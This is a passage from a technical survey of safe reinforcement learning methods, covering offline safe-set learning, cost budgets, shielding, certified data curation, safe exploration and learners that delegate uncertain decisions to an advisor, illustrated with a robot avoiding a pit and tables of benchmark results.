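2. At round k, label a recorded transition 1 if it involved no violation and its next state is in the set from round k − 1. Otherwise label it 0.
3. Train a network to estimate, for each state, the probability that the behaviour policy's next transition has label 1.
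4. Keep a state from the previous set if this estimate is at least a threshold p_min.
5. Also keep any recorded state that at least k safe transitions followed in its own trajectory.

The last step protects against wrongly removing a state. The recursion can't restore that state, and its absence can cause earlier states to be removed too. A state wrongly kept can still be removed in a later round. The labels are always 0 or 1, so they don't fade with distance as discounted values do.

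The main theorem concerns a subset C of the safe states. From every state in C, the behaviour policy must have a probability of at least α of making a violation-free transition that stays in C. Suppose also that the estimates in step 3 are never more than ε₊ too high or ε₋ too low. If transitions are deterministic and

ε₊ < p_min ≤ α − ε₋,

then the learned set at every round k contains all of C and nothing outside the true Kₖ. With α = 0.1, ε₊ = 0.03 and ε₋ = 0.04, the threshold p_min must be above 0.03 and at most 0.06. A state with no safe continuation has a true probability of zero, so its estimate is at most 0.03 and it falls below the threshold. A state in C has a true probability of at least 0.1 and an estimate of at least 0.06, so it stays. If the two errors added up to 0.1 or more, no threshold would work. Wang and Zhang used p_min = 0.1 in their experiments. With the same errors,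 this value would require α to be at least 0.14.

The bound α applies to each step separately. With α = 0.1, the theorem still holds even if the behaviour policy has only a one in ten billion chance of staying in C for ten steps. The recursion can therefore combine recorded transitions to identify safe routes that no recorded trajectory completed.

A longer horizon and more coverage change the learned set in opposite directions, but neither changes the true kernel. For a fixed dataset, the learned set shrinks as the horizon grows, because each round removes states from which a violation is unavoidable. More coverage enlarges the set by letting the learner recover more of the true kernel. If operators use the only safe action in some state 2 per cent of the time, the theorem's guarantee with α = 0.1 does not apply to that state. Adding data from a second policy that often uses the action can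 raise its share above 10 per cent.

The theorem fails when outcomes are random. Suppose "fast" were the only action at the Ledge. The exact recursion would remove the Ledge in the first round, because its only action could lead to the Pit. But the learned set would keep the Ledge, because half of the recorded transitions would have label 1, and an estimate of 0.5 is far above any threshold in the example.

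Wang and Zhang first tested the method on a Dubins car, a simple model of a vehicle that moves at constant speed and can only steer. The car had to avoid a circular obstacle. Because it cannot stop, a crash may become unavoidable well before the car touches the obstacle. They computed the true kernel numerically on a fine grid and compared it with sets learned from 200,000 transitions. FVI, the third method in the table, requires the car's dynamics as input.

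| Method | Overlap with the true kernel | Unsafe states accepted | Safe states rejected | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoViL | 99.34% | 0.42% | 0.62% | 46 seconds |
| FISOR | 94.48% | 0.00% | 5.52% | 84 seconds |
| FVI | 99.07% | 0.21% | 0.91% | 2,985 seconds |

MoViL's set was the closest to the kernel, but it included some states from which the car could not avoid crashing. FISOR's set included no such states, but it excluded more than 5% of the safe ones. FISOR's errors may be preferable if a crash is much worse than a detour.

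For the benchmark tasks, MoViL adds a policy that imitates the fifth of the low-cost trajectories with the highest reward. Two more networks each estimate the probability that a proposed action is safe and leads to a state in the learned set. If the lower estimate is below 0.99, the controller chooses the action with the lowest predicted cost from ten candidates. This check would block "fast" at the Ledge. It would also permit an action with a 1 per cent risk, and taking such a risk at each of 300 steps would give a 0.95 probability of a violation.

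The table gives average results on the BulletGym and MetaDrive tasks with a cost limit of 10.

| Method | BulletGym reward | BulletGym cost | MetaDrive reward | MetaDrive cost | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoViL | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.03 | 17 of 17 |
| GSCO, which limits how far a generative policy moves from the data | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.42 | 0.15 | 17 of 17 |
| FISOR | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 16 of 17 |
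| LSPC, which learns a constrained space of safe actions | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 1.09 | 9 of 17 |

These are strong results, but MoViL's policies still had some violations. A normalised cost of 0.04 means an average cost of about 0.4 per episode. On BulletGym, the imitation policy without the safety check had the highest reward of the variants tested, and its cost was close to the limit. The check therefore accounts for most of the reduction below the limit, although selecting low-cost trajectories also contributes. Each result comes from 60 evaluation episodes, too few to detect rare accidents.

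### Safe sets for a cost budget

Some activities cannot avoid every cost, and the practical limit is then a total. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, extend the idea of a safe set to this case. Let V_C(s) be the lowest expected future cost that any policy can achieve from state s, and Q_C(s, a) the same quantity if the first action is a. For a remaining budget δ, the safe states and the allowed actions are

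S(δ) = {s : V_C(s) ≤ δ} and A(s, δ) = {a : Q_C(s, a) ≤ δ}.

A larger budget gives larger sets. If entering the Pit costs 1 and later costs are not discounted, "careful" has an expected cost of 0 and "fast" has an expected cost of 0.5. With a budget of 0.05 at the Ledge, the robot may use only "careful".

The controller has to update the budget as it spends it. In a deterministic environment it can subtract each cost, and a policy that always takes allowed actions will stay within the budget. Random outcomes break this rule. Suppose the robot has a budget of 0.5 and uses "fast". If it lands in the Pit, it faces a cost of 1 with only 0.5 left, so no action is allowed. Brahmanage and Kumar use a different update:

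δ′ = V_C(s′) + (δ − Q_C(s, a)) / γ.

After "fast", this gives a budget of 1 in the Pit and 0 at the Dock, which still averages 0.5. In general, the cost of a step plus the discounted average of the next budget equals the current budget. Any policy that takes only allowed actions therefore has an expected total cost within the initial budget, provided the cost values are exact and some policy can meet that budget.

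The guarantee covers the average over many runs. In a single run, a robot that falls receives enough extra budget to cover the fall. In another respect, the method is stricter than necessary. A policy that chose "fast" on one visit in ten to the Ledge would have an expected cost of 0.05 there, which is within the budget, but the method rules out "fast" because that action's expected cost is 0.5.

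To learn from fixed data, Brahmanage and Kumar first estimate the lowest achievable costs, ignoring reward. They then give each recorded transition a random budget large enough to allow its action, and train an ordinary offline learner on the resulting data. This uses every transition and produces one policy for all budgets. The exact guarantee doesn't hold for learned cost values, which may be too low for rare actions.

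The method kept its average cost within the limit on all 38 DSRL tasks and had the best reward among the safe methods on 16 of them. Its average normalised costs were 0.57 on SafetyGym, 0.67 on BulletGym and 0.81 on MetaDrive. These are much closer to the limit than MoViL's, as expected from a method that allows costs up to the limit. Brahmanage and Kumar averaged over three cost limits, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. There was also large variation around the averages. On one robot button-pressing task, the normalised cost was 0.79 with a standard deviation of 2.10.

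They also used about two years of ship tracks from the Singapore Strait. The learner had to steer a vessel to its destination while trying to stay at least 555 metres from other ships. In congested traffic, its rate of encounters within that distance was 0.26, compared with 0.30 for human captains, and it reached its destination 88 per cent of the time. A competing method reduced the rate to 0.11 but never reached the destination. The reported variation was 0.03, so the gain over the captains is modest. The other ships in the simulation followed their recorded tracks and did not react to the learner's vessel.

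### Blocking actions with a shield

A shield prevents a policy from choosing actions that are too risky. Computing one normally requires a model of the environment. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) instead builds the shield from a dataset by allowing for the worst model that is plausible given the data.

They first replace each transition probability with an interval around its estimate. If the dataset contains N uses of a state-action pair, the margin on each side is

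η = √(ln(2/δ_T) / (2N)),

where δ_T is the permitted chance that one interval is wrong. They set δ_T to a total error probability δ divided by the number of possible transitions, so all intervals are correct together with probability at least 1 − δ.

The next step is to calculate the probability of reaching a target state without entering an unsafe one. The calculation gives targets a value of 1 and unsafe states a value of 0, and works backwards:

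Q(s, a) = min over P in the intervals of Σ P(s′) · V(s′), with V(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a).

The minimum corresponds to the most harmful probabilities that fit the intervals, and the maximum to the assumption that the policy behaves as safely as it can afterwards. The shield allows an action only if Q(s, a) is above 1 − θ, which means that the worst-case probability of violation is below θ. If every state has at least one such action, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every allowed action also keeps the probability of violation below θ in the real environment.

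This method assumes that the possible transitions are known. For the robot, "careful", "shortcut" and the move to the Hall each have only one possible outcome, so their probabilities must be 1, and the shield can clear them without any data. Only "fast" depends on the dataset. With two recorded uses and δ = 0.1, the margin is larger than 1, so the intervals give no information about the probabilities, and the shield blocks "fast" at any reasonable θ.

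Without the list of possible transitions, the learner would also have to allow for an unseen fall after "careful". If an action has failure rate u, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − u)ⁿ, and any u that makes this chance less than 5 per cent can be ruled out at 95 per cent confidence. This rule gives the earlier lower bound of 0.22 on the success rate of "fast" after two lucky uses, which leaves a failure rate of up to 0.78 possible. To show that "careful" fails at most one time in ten, the learner needs 29 successes and no failures. The behaviour policy uses "careful" on 8 per cent of trajectories, so this takes about 363 trajectories on average. With the formula for η, which Galesloot and colleagues chose for its simplicity, the learner would need 185 successes at the same confidence, or more than 2,300 trajectories.

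The limit θ also does not cap the risk over a whole trajectory, because the shield does not count risks already taken. Suppose the robot crosses ten ledges in a row and can choose at each one between a safe action and one with a 4 per cent chance of a fall. With θ = 0.05 and accurate intervals, the shield allows the risky action every time, because a safe continuation always exists. A policy that takes it at all ten ledges falls with probability 0.34. A limit on the whole trajectory would need to include the accumulated risk, which Galesloot and colleagues leave out to keep the computation manageable.

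They combined the shield with safe policy improvement, a family of methods that start from the behaviour policy and change it only where the data justify a change. One of these, SPIBB, copies the behaviour policy's probabilities for any state-action pair that appears too rarely in the data, so it also copies any dangerous behaviour there. The shielded version sets the probability of each blocked action to zero and divides the removed probability equally among the allowed actions.

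The experiments covered four problems with between 26 and about 118,000 states, with 1,000 repetitions for each problem. The shield helped most when data were scarce. In the largest problem, a maze with two moving ghosts, the worst 1 per cent of shielded runs did better on average than the full set of unshielded runs at every dataset size. On Frozen Lake, a grid with holes, shielded policies learned from small datasets avoided the holes but never reached the goal.

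Three of the four problems in these experiments used a loose limit of θ = 0.2. When no action met the limit, the shield allowed the actions closest to meeting it, a case the guarantee doesn't cover. The shielded policies therefore started with slightly negative average reward in the randomly generated problems. Galesloot and colleagues inferred safety from the sign of the reward, because only unsafe states had negative rewards, so the results don't directly give the probability of a violation.

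### Certifying the data instead of the policy

All these methods need to know which states or transitions are unsafe. Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, consider a supervisor who cannot write down a cost function but can say which of two short clips looks safer and whether a complete episode exceeded its budget. They train a network on the clip comparisons to give each state a safety score, average the scores over each trajectory, and imitate only the trajectories whose average is above a threshold.

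The procedure sets the threshold using a separate random sample of 200 trajectories from the dataset, each labelled as within or over budget. It first tests the strictest candidate, which keeps the top 15 per cent of trajectories, or about 30 of the 200. If a quarter of a large group were unsafe, the chance of finding four or fewer unsafe trajectories in a sample of 30 would be just under 10 per cent. Finding four or fewer therefore certifies the top 15 per cent at α = 0.25 and δ = 0.1, where α is the permitted share of unsafe trajectories and δ the permitted error probability. The procedure then tests looser thresholds one by one and stops at the first failure. If the strictest candidate fails, it issues no certificate and falls back on a cautious selection.

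The procedure is guaranteed to have a probability of at most δ of certifying a selection in which more than a share α of trajectories are unsafe. That probability is over the random choice of the labelled sample, and the share refers to trajectories in the existing dataset, so the guarantee does not cover the trajectories that the new policy will produce. When certificates are rare, most of them may still be wrong. For Ant, a four-legged robot, fewer than 1 per cent of samples led to a certificate, and all of those certificates were false.

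Haroon and Fleming tested the method on 15 DSRL tasks. The policies stayed within budget on 12, but the procedure issued a certificate on only four. Data with few over-budget trajectories can still produce an unsafe policy. On Swimmer, 14.5 per cent of the selected trajectories were over budget, below the permitted 25 per cent, but the resulting policy had an average cost of 58.9 against a budget of 20. Even when every trajectory was correctly labelled and only those within budget were imitated, the policy exceeded the budget on three of 20 tasks. Small imitation errors can push an episode from just below the budget to above it.

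Selection can still help a stronger learner. The Constrained Decision Transformer, a sequence model, exceeded the budget on two navigation tasks when trained on all the data, even with a much stricter cost target. When Haroon and Fleming retrained it on the certified selections available for four tasks, all 36 runs stayed within budget.

Keeping whole trajectories was essential. When the researchers instead gave more weight to individual transitions that looked safe, policies often exceeded the budget, even with exact costs. Avoiding a hazard may take several coordinated steps, and weighting them separately can break up the manoeuvre.

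### Comparing the assumptions

| Method | Safety information required | Random outcomes | States | Condition for the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | Violations in the recorded states | Averaged, so small risks can pass | Continuous | Exact hazard values, with γ approaching 1 |
| MoViL | Violations on recorded transitions | Not covered by the main theorem | Continuous | Known limits on estimation error and enough safe behaviour in the data |
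| Budget-conditioned reachability | Cost of every recorded transition | Covered, for expected cost | Continuous | Exact cost values |
| Shielding from data | Unsafe states, target states and possible transitions | Covered | Finite | Correct intervals and an allowed action in every state |
| Certified Safety Curation | Clip comparisons and 200 episode labels | No restriction | Finite or continuous | Labelled trajectories drawn at random from the dataset |

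Shielding and Certified Safety Curation both derive guarantees with a stated confidence level from a finite number of records. The shield's guarantee covers actions in the real environment and requires a finite state space with known connections. Certified Safety Curation's guarantee covers only the recorded trajectories, so the method works as easily with camera images as with five rooms. MoViL also sets some trajectories aside for calibration, but using them to adjust its probability estimates doesn't prove that the errors stay within the theorem's limits at every state.

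In practice, the choice of method depends on which assumption the operator can check. An operator with a floor plan can list the possible transitions and use a shield. An operator with a camera-equipped robot and no floor plan can label episodes but must then test the finished policy separately.

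## Enlarging the trusted set by collecting data safely

A shield or a learned kernel can cover only what its dataset allows. A learner that may collect new data can enlarge the set it trusts, but the most useful measurements lie at the edge of that set, where the danger is most uncertain. Waiting for the behaviour policy to reach new states by chance would enlarge the visited set, but that set would also include falls. Reward-free exploration would direct the robot towards the Pit. A cautious learner at the edge can instead stay inside the trusted set, leave it when it has established that it can return, or let someone else choose the action.

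### Exploring without losing the way back

Most exploration algorithms with efficiency guarantees assume that the environment is ergodic, meaning that any state can be reached from any other under some policy. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, argue that most physical systems are not ergodic. For example, a robot helicopter that crashes while learning to fly cannot take off again. The guarantees fail in such systems because an algorithm that favours rarely visited states will eventually enter one it can't leave, and it will learn little after that.

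Their replacement is a constraint on policies. The learner leaves a home state s₀ under an outbound policy, and at some time T an operator recalls it. The outbound policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy for which

Pr(the learner gets from its state at time T back to s₀) ≥ δ.

This probability covers the learner's uncertainty about the environment as well as random outcomes.

Suppose the Dock had a door back to Start and the robot could make repeated trips. Each trip under the behaviour policy ends in the Pit with probability 0.01, so after n trips the robot can still get home with probability 0.99ⁿ. The policy is 0.95-safe if the recall comes after five trips but not if it comes after six, although the states and actions are the same. Moldovan and Abbeel define safety for policies rather than for sets of states because the risk also depends on how often the policy visits a state.

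The learner must choose its return policy without knowing which possible environment is the real one. For example, the way home may be equally likely to be the left or the right fork, with no way to undo a wrong turn. A route home certainly exists, but the learner will find it only half the time. Planning with average probabilities can also overestimate the chance of return. Suppose a door either always opens or never does, with equal probability. In the average model, each push opens the door with probability 0.5, so a learner that keeps pushing nearly always gets through. In reality, it has a 50% chance of being locked in, however many times it pushes.

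Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore plan with the average model but subtract a penalty for uncertainty at each step. If a move either always works or never works, and the learner assigns probability p to its working, the penalty is 2p(1 − p), which is 0.5 for the door and zero when p is 0 or 1. They prove that the penalised estimate never exceeds the true probability of getting home, so every policy that satisfies the constraint on this estimate is δ-safe, though some δ-safe policies do not satisfy it. The learner first computes the best return policy, then the best exploration policy that satisfies the constraint.

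In one grid world, a move was safe with probability 0.8, but the method estimated the risk at 0.4, twice its true value, so it would make the move only if δ was below 0.6. The safe explorer still uncovered more squares than ordinary explorers in randomly generated grids, because the ordinary explorers got stuck. In a simulation of a rover on a 2-by-1-kilometre area of Mars, the ordinary explorer soon drove into a crater it couldn't leave. With δ = 0.98, the safe explorer reduced the entropy of the height map, a measure of its uncertainty, by more than twice as much in 15,000 steps. Its planning took about six seconds per step, compared with under two for the ordinary explorer.

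Because the learner replans and renews the guarantee after every step, small risks can add up over a long run, as they can under a shield.

### Safe, reachable and returnable states

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) proves a guarantee for the whole exploration, in a more restricted setting. Actions have deterministic outcomes, which are given to the algorithm, SafeMDP. Each state s has an unknown safety value r(s), which must stay at or above a threshold h, and SafeMDP can measure r(s), with some noise, only by visiting s. It starts with a set S₀ of states that are certain to be safe and reachable from one another. S₀ may be a single state where the robot can wait.

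The trusted set grows through three operators. The first finds the states that the learner can classify as safe from what it knows about a trusted set S:

R_safe(S) = S ∪ {s : r(s′) − ε − L·d(s, s′) > h for some s′ in S}.

Here d is the distance between two states, ε is the accuracy of the measurements, and L is a Lipschitz constant, the most that r can change per unit of distance. The second operator, R_reach(S), adds every state the robot can reach from S in one action. The third, R_ret, keeps the states from which the robot can get back to S, in any number of steps, while passing only through states in R_safe(S). A state joins the trusted set if it passes all three tests. The learner then repeats the expansion from the larger set until the set stops growing.

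Suppose five positions lie in a row, one metre apart, with safety values of 2.5, 2.0, 1.5, 0.8 and −0.1, and that h = 0, ε = 0.2 and L = 1 per metre. The robot can wait or move one position left or right, but it cannot climb back up a kerb that drops from position 3 to position 4. It starts at position 1, where the value is known to be at least 2.5 − 0.2 = 2.3. The value must then be at least 1.3 at position 2 and at least 0.3 at position 3, so both are safe. At position 4 the bound is −0.7, which is below h and so does not show that the position is safe. Position 3 is two moves away, so only position 2 joins the set in the first expansion.

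| Expansion | Trusted set before | Classified as safe | Reachable in one step | Able to return | Trusted set after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {1} | {1, 2, 3} | {1, 2} | {1, 2, 3} | {1, 2} |
| 2 | {1, 2} | {1, 2, 3} | {1, 2, 3} | {1, 2, 3} | {1, 2, 3} |
| 3 | {1, 2, 3} | {1, 2, 3, 4} | {1, 2, 3, 4} | {1, 2, 3} | {1, 2, 3} |

The learner can tell that position 4 is safe, but SafeMDP excludes it because the kerb would stop the robot from getting back. SafeMDP requires a way back so that the robot can keep exploring. The viability kernel would include position 4, because the robot could wait there safely forever.

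The robot had no data from position 2 when it first trusted that position. It relied instead on a map showing where the move would lead, a limit L on how fast safety can change, and a starting point that someone had vouched for. The limit is the easiest of these to get wrong. Without the kerb, a cautious L of 1.5 would needlessly keep the robot out of position 4. If L were 0.5, the first expansion would classify all five positions as safe, even position 5, because 2.5 − 0.2 − 4 × 0.5 = 0.3.

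### From the operators to an algorithm

The real algorithm has to work from noisy measurements, so it uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts r at every state, with predictions that are less certain further from the measured states. It uses the lower end of the model's confidence interval in place of r(s′) − ε. SafeMDP looks for trusted states where a good result would let it classify a new state as safe. It takes the shortest safe path to the one with the widest interval, measures r there, and updates the model. It stops when the intervals at all such states are narrow enough.

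If r is smooth enough and the intervals are correctly scaled, the algorithm never visits an unsafe state, with a probability that the user chooses. With the same probability, after a finite number of measurements, its trusted set contains every state that repeated expansion with accuracy ε could reach, and only states that perfect measurements would allow. The bound on the number of measurements grows as the safe region gets larger and as ε gets smaller.

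The scaling that the theorem requires is extreme. The intervals extend √β standard deviations to each side, where

β = 2B + 300 · I · ln³(t/p).

B limits the size and roughness of r, I is the most information that t measurements can give about r, and p is the permitted probability of failure. Even if B and I were both 1, a hundred measurements with p = 0.05 would give about 363 standard deviations, and with a value that large, few real robots would ever leave the starting set.

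Turchetta and colleagues set β to 2 in their experiment, so their confidence intervals extend 1.4 standard deviations on either side of the mean. If the model is correct, the true value falls below such an interval about 8 per cent of the time. They also classified transitions directly from the intervals, without using the Lipschitz constant, and tuned the model for both safety and good exploration. They left some safety margin by setting the threshold at a slope of 25 degrees for a rover that can climb 30.

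The terrain was a 120-by-70-metre area of Mars in one-metre squares, with a hill too steep to climb and a crater too steep to leave. Each method ran for 525 measurements or until it attempted an unsafe move. SafeMDP explored over 80 per cent of the safely reachable area without attempting an unsafe move. A version that did not check whether it could return soon got stuck, and a version that ignored the slopes crossed the edge of the crater and attempted an unsafe move. A third version measured wherever it was most uncertain, whether or not the result could enlarge the set. It stayed safe but covered only a small part of the area. The experiment shows that a learner needs both the safety test and the return test. Because it did not meet the theorem's conditions, it is weaker evidence for the theorem.

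### Continuous motion, and dynamics that the learner must discover

*Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach from grids to continuous motion, such as that of a car or drone, with known dynamics and an unknown constraint q(x) ≥ 0. It replaces the separate reach and return operators with one set, which contains every state on a trajectory that lasts at most T, starts and ends in a known safe set, and satisfies the constraint throughout. The robot may measure anywhere in this set where the confidence interval is at least ε wide, and it finishes when no such place is left.

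With high probability, the robot stays safe and explores everything that it can safely reach and return from within T, up to accuracy ε. SafeMDP's bound on the number of measurements is proportional to the size of the safe region, which could be a factor of thousands on the Mars grid. The new bound doesn't have this factor, so a finer grid does not raise it. If the robot only has to reach a goal, it can stop exploring as soon as no state that might still prove safe is better than the best state already in the trusted set.

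The guarantee requires that the robot can get arbitrarily close to the edge of its trusted set and still turn back. Prajapat and colleagues give the counterexample of a pendulum that can only swing anticlockwise. By the time the pendulum is close enough to detect an obstacle, it can no longer avoid a collision. Cars, wheeled robots and drones usually meet the requirement.

In 40 simulated runs across ten environments, a wheeled robot always explored the full safe area without a violation. The researchers drew the obstacles at random from the same kind of Gaussian process that the robot used to predict them, so the robot's model was correct by construction. Like the Mars experiment, these runs used a small fixed β (3).

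*Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Direct Construction of Safe Set from Trajectory Data* (Choi, Strong and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, assumes that the unsafe states are known but the system's dynamics are not. The learner starts with recorded trajectories, a Lipschitz constant for the dynamics, and a backup policy that can keep the system in a small safe region indefinitely.

Each record consists of a state, a control and the resulting velocity. Suppose a control moved a vehicle away from a cliff at 2 metres per second at one point, and the velocity under a fixed control can change by at most 0.5 metres per second per metre of distance. Three metres from that point, the same control must still move the vehicle away from the cliff at 0.5 metres per second or more, but five metres from it, the control might move the vehicle towards the cliff. The method assumes the worst velocity that each record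 allows, picks the record with the best worst case, and computes the states from which the vehicle is certain to return to the backup region.

Data collection then proceeds in rounds:

1. Start new trajectories inside the current safe set, mostly near its edge.
2. Explore freely while well inside the set.
3. Near the edge, switch to the control that the records show to be safe.
4. In the backup region, use the backup policy.
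5. Recompute the safe set with the new data.

If the Lipschitz constant and the backup policy are valid, the computed set always lies within the true safe set and no trajectory enters an unsafe state. The researchers tested the method on a simulated XV-15, an aircraft that tilts its rotors to change from hovering to forward flight. After 20 rounds and 430 one-second flights, all safe, the computed set covered 51.6 per cent of the true safe set's volume.

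Each round took about 40 minutes on a powerful graphics card, although the state had only three dimensions. A fourth dimension with a hundred grid points would make the grid a hundred times larger. Choi and colleagues estimated the Lipschitz constants from existing flight data and acknowledge that tight values may be hard to find in advance. Underestimating the constants invalidates the guarantee, while overestimating them shrinks the set.

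Both methods assume that an action in a given state always has the same result, so neither could handle "fast" at the Ledge. Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2021), in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, allow random outcomes with unknown probabilities. Their learner receives a list of analogies, each with a limit on how far the outcome probabilities of two state-action pairs can differ. They compare this to a tightrope walker practising on a rope close to the ground. The robot's equivalent would be a practice ledge with a mat in place of the Pit. Enough runs there would show that "fast" fails half the time, without the robot falling into the Pit.

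With high probability, this learner never takes a dangerous action, however long it runs, and it does noticeably worse than the best safe policy on only a limited number of steps. The limit depends on the smallest positive transition probability, so very rare outcomes can make learning slow. The learner must also know from the start which actions are immediately dangerous, and the designer must supply correct analogies. If the real ledge is slippery and the practice one is not, what the robot learns on the practice ledge will be wrong for the real one.

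| Method | How the system moves | Where the hazards are | Why the learner trusts an unvisited state |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ-safe exploration | Uncertain, with a prior belief | Wherever there is no way home | The prior belief |
| SafeMDP | Known, not random | Unknown | Safety changes slowly with distance |
| SAGEMPC, the algorithm of Prajapat and colleagues | Known, not random | Unknown | The constraint changes smoothly |
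| Data-driven Hamiltonian | Unknown, not random | Known | The dynamics change slowly with distance |
| Analogous Safe-state Exploration | Unknown and random | Immediate dangers known, delayed ones unknown | A supplied analogy |

### Handing over to an advisor

Sometimes an agent has no evidence about where an action leads. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes two environments with two actions each. In the first, action a earns a reward of 1 at every step, while b leads to a trap that earns nothing forever. In the second, the actions are swapped. No algorithm can do well in both, because it would have to try an action to find out which environment it is in, and that action could lead to the trap. The robot's shortcut poses the same problem if it might lead to the Pit.

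Kosoy's learner can hand any single decision to an advisor, who acts in its place while it watches. The advisor need not be very good, but has to meet two conditions in every state:

- The advisor never takes an action that reduces the reward achievable in the long run.
- The advisor takes an optimal action with probability greater than ε.

The learner begins with a finite list of hypotheses, each of which describes both the environment and the advisor. It picks one at random according to its current beliefs and intends to follow the best policy under that hypothesis for a fixed number of steps. Before each action, it checks whether every remaining hypothesis gives the advisor some chance of taking that action in that state. If so, the action can't lead into a trap under any of them, and the learner takes it. Otherwise, it delegates to the advisor. After each step, it updates its beliefs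 and discards hypotheses that have become very unlikely.

Let regret be the shortfall from the best possible policy, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. With N hypotheses and discount factor γ close enough to 1, it is at most of order

[N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + |A|) · (t + 1)]^(1/4) · (1 − γ)^(1/4),

where |A| is the number of actions and t measures the cost of mistakes that are not fatal. The number of delegations grows only as (1 − γ)^(−1/4). If γ rises from 0.99 to 0.9999, the effective horizon grows from 100 to 10,000 steps. The bound on regret falls by a factor of about 3, and the number of delegations rises by the same factor, so the advisor handles a much smaller share of the decisions.

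The learner can do better than its advisor, since an advisor who chooses well only one time in twenty still reveals which actions are harmless. However, the bound limits average reward, so there is still a small chance of falling into a trap, in particular because the learner may discard the true hypothesis after an unlucky run. Having ten times as many hypotheses raises the bound on regret more than thirtyfold.

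The strongest objection concerns the advisor's first condition. The operators who produced the robot's dataset violate it by choosing "fast" on a fifth of their visits to the Ledge. A learner that assumed they met it would conclude that "fast" was harmless after seeing them choose it once. Even a careful advisor who rarely slips may make a fatal mistake over many delegations. The regret formula also omits the demand on the advisor's attention. The advisor must be available whenever the learner is unsure and must answer before the situation changes.

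Kosoy's analysis covers only finitely many states, so it does not suit a robot that never sees the same camera image twice. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* investigated the conditions under which a learner that can ask a supervisor for help is sure to avoid irreparable harm.

This 2024 paper dealt only with avoiding harm, which a learner could achieve by doing nothing useful. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) also requires the learner to earn a high reward, and it allows infinitely many states.

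Their learner starts with no knowledge of the environment. At any step it can ask a mentor to show what they would do in the current state. It can apply the answer to similar states, but less reliably as the distance grows. It asks when a situation is unfamiliar and otherwise follows an ordinary learning algorithm. The states close to those it has asked about therefore serve as the visited set, which the learner enlarges by asking instead of experimenting.

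Plaut and colleagues prove that, as the run gets longer, both the average loss per step relative to the mentor and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question approach zero. The total loss over T steps grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions of the state space. By this bound, halving the average loss takes 16 times as many steps in one dimension, 64 times in two, and about four million times in ten. A camera image has far more than ten dimensions, so the result shows that such learning is possible in principle but does not yet give a practical training time.

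Measuring regret against the mentor also limits how safe the learner is guaranteed to be. If the mentor falls into the Pit on one trip in a hundred, a learner that does the same has no regret. The questions become rarer but may never stop, so someone may have to remain on call for as long as the robot runs.
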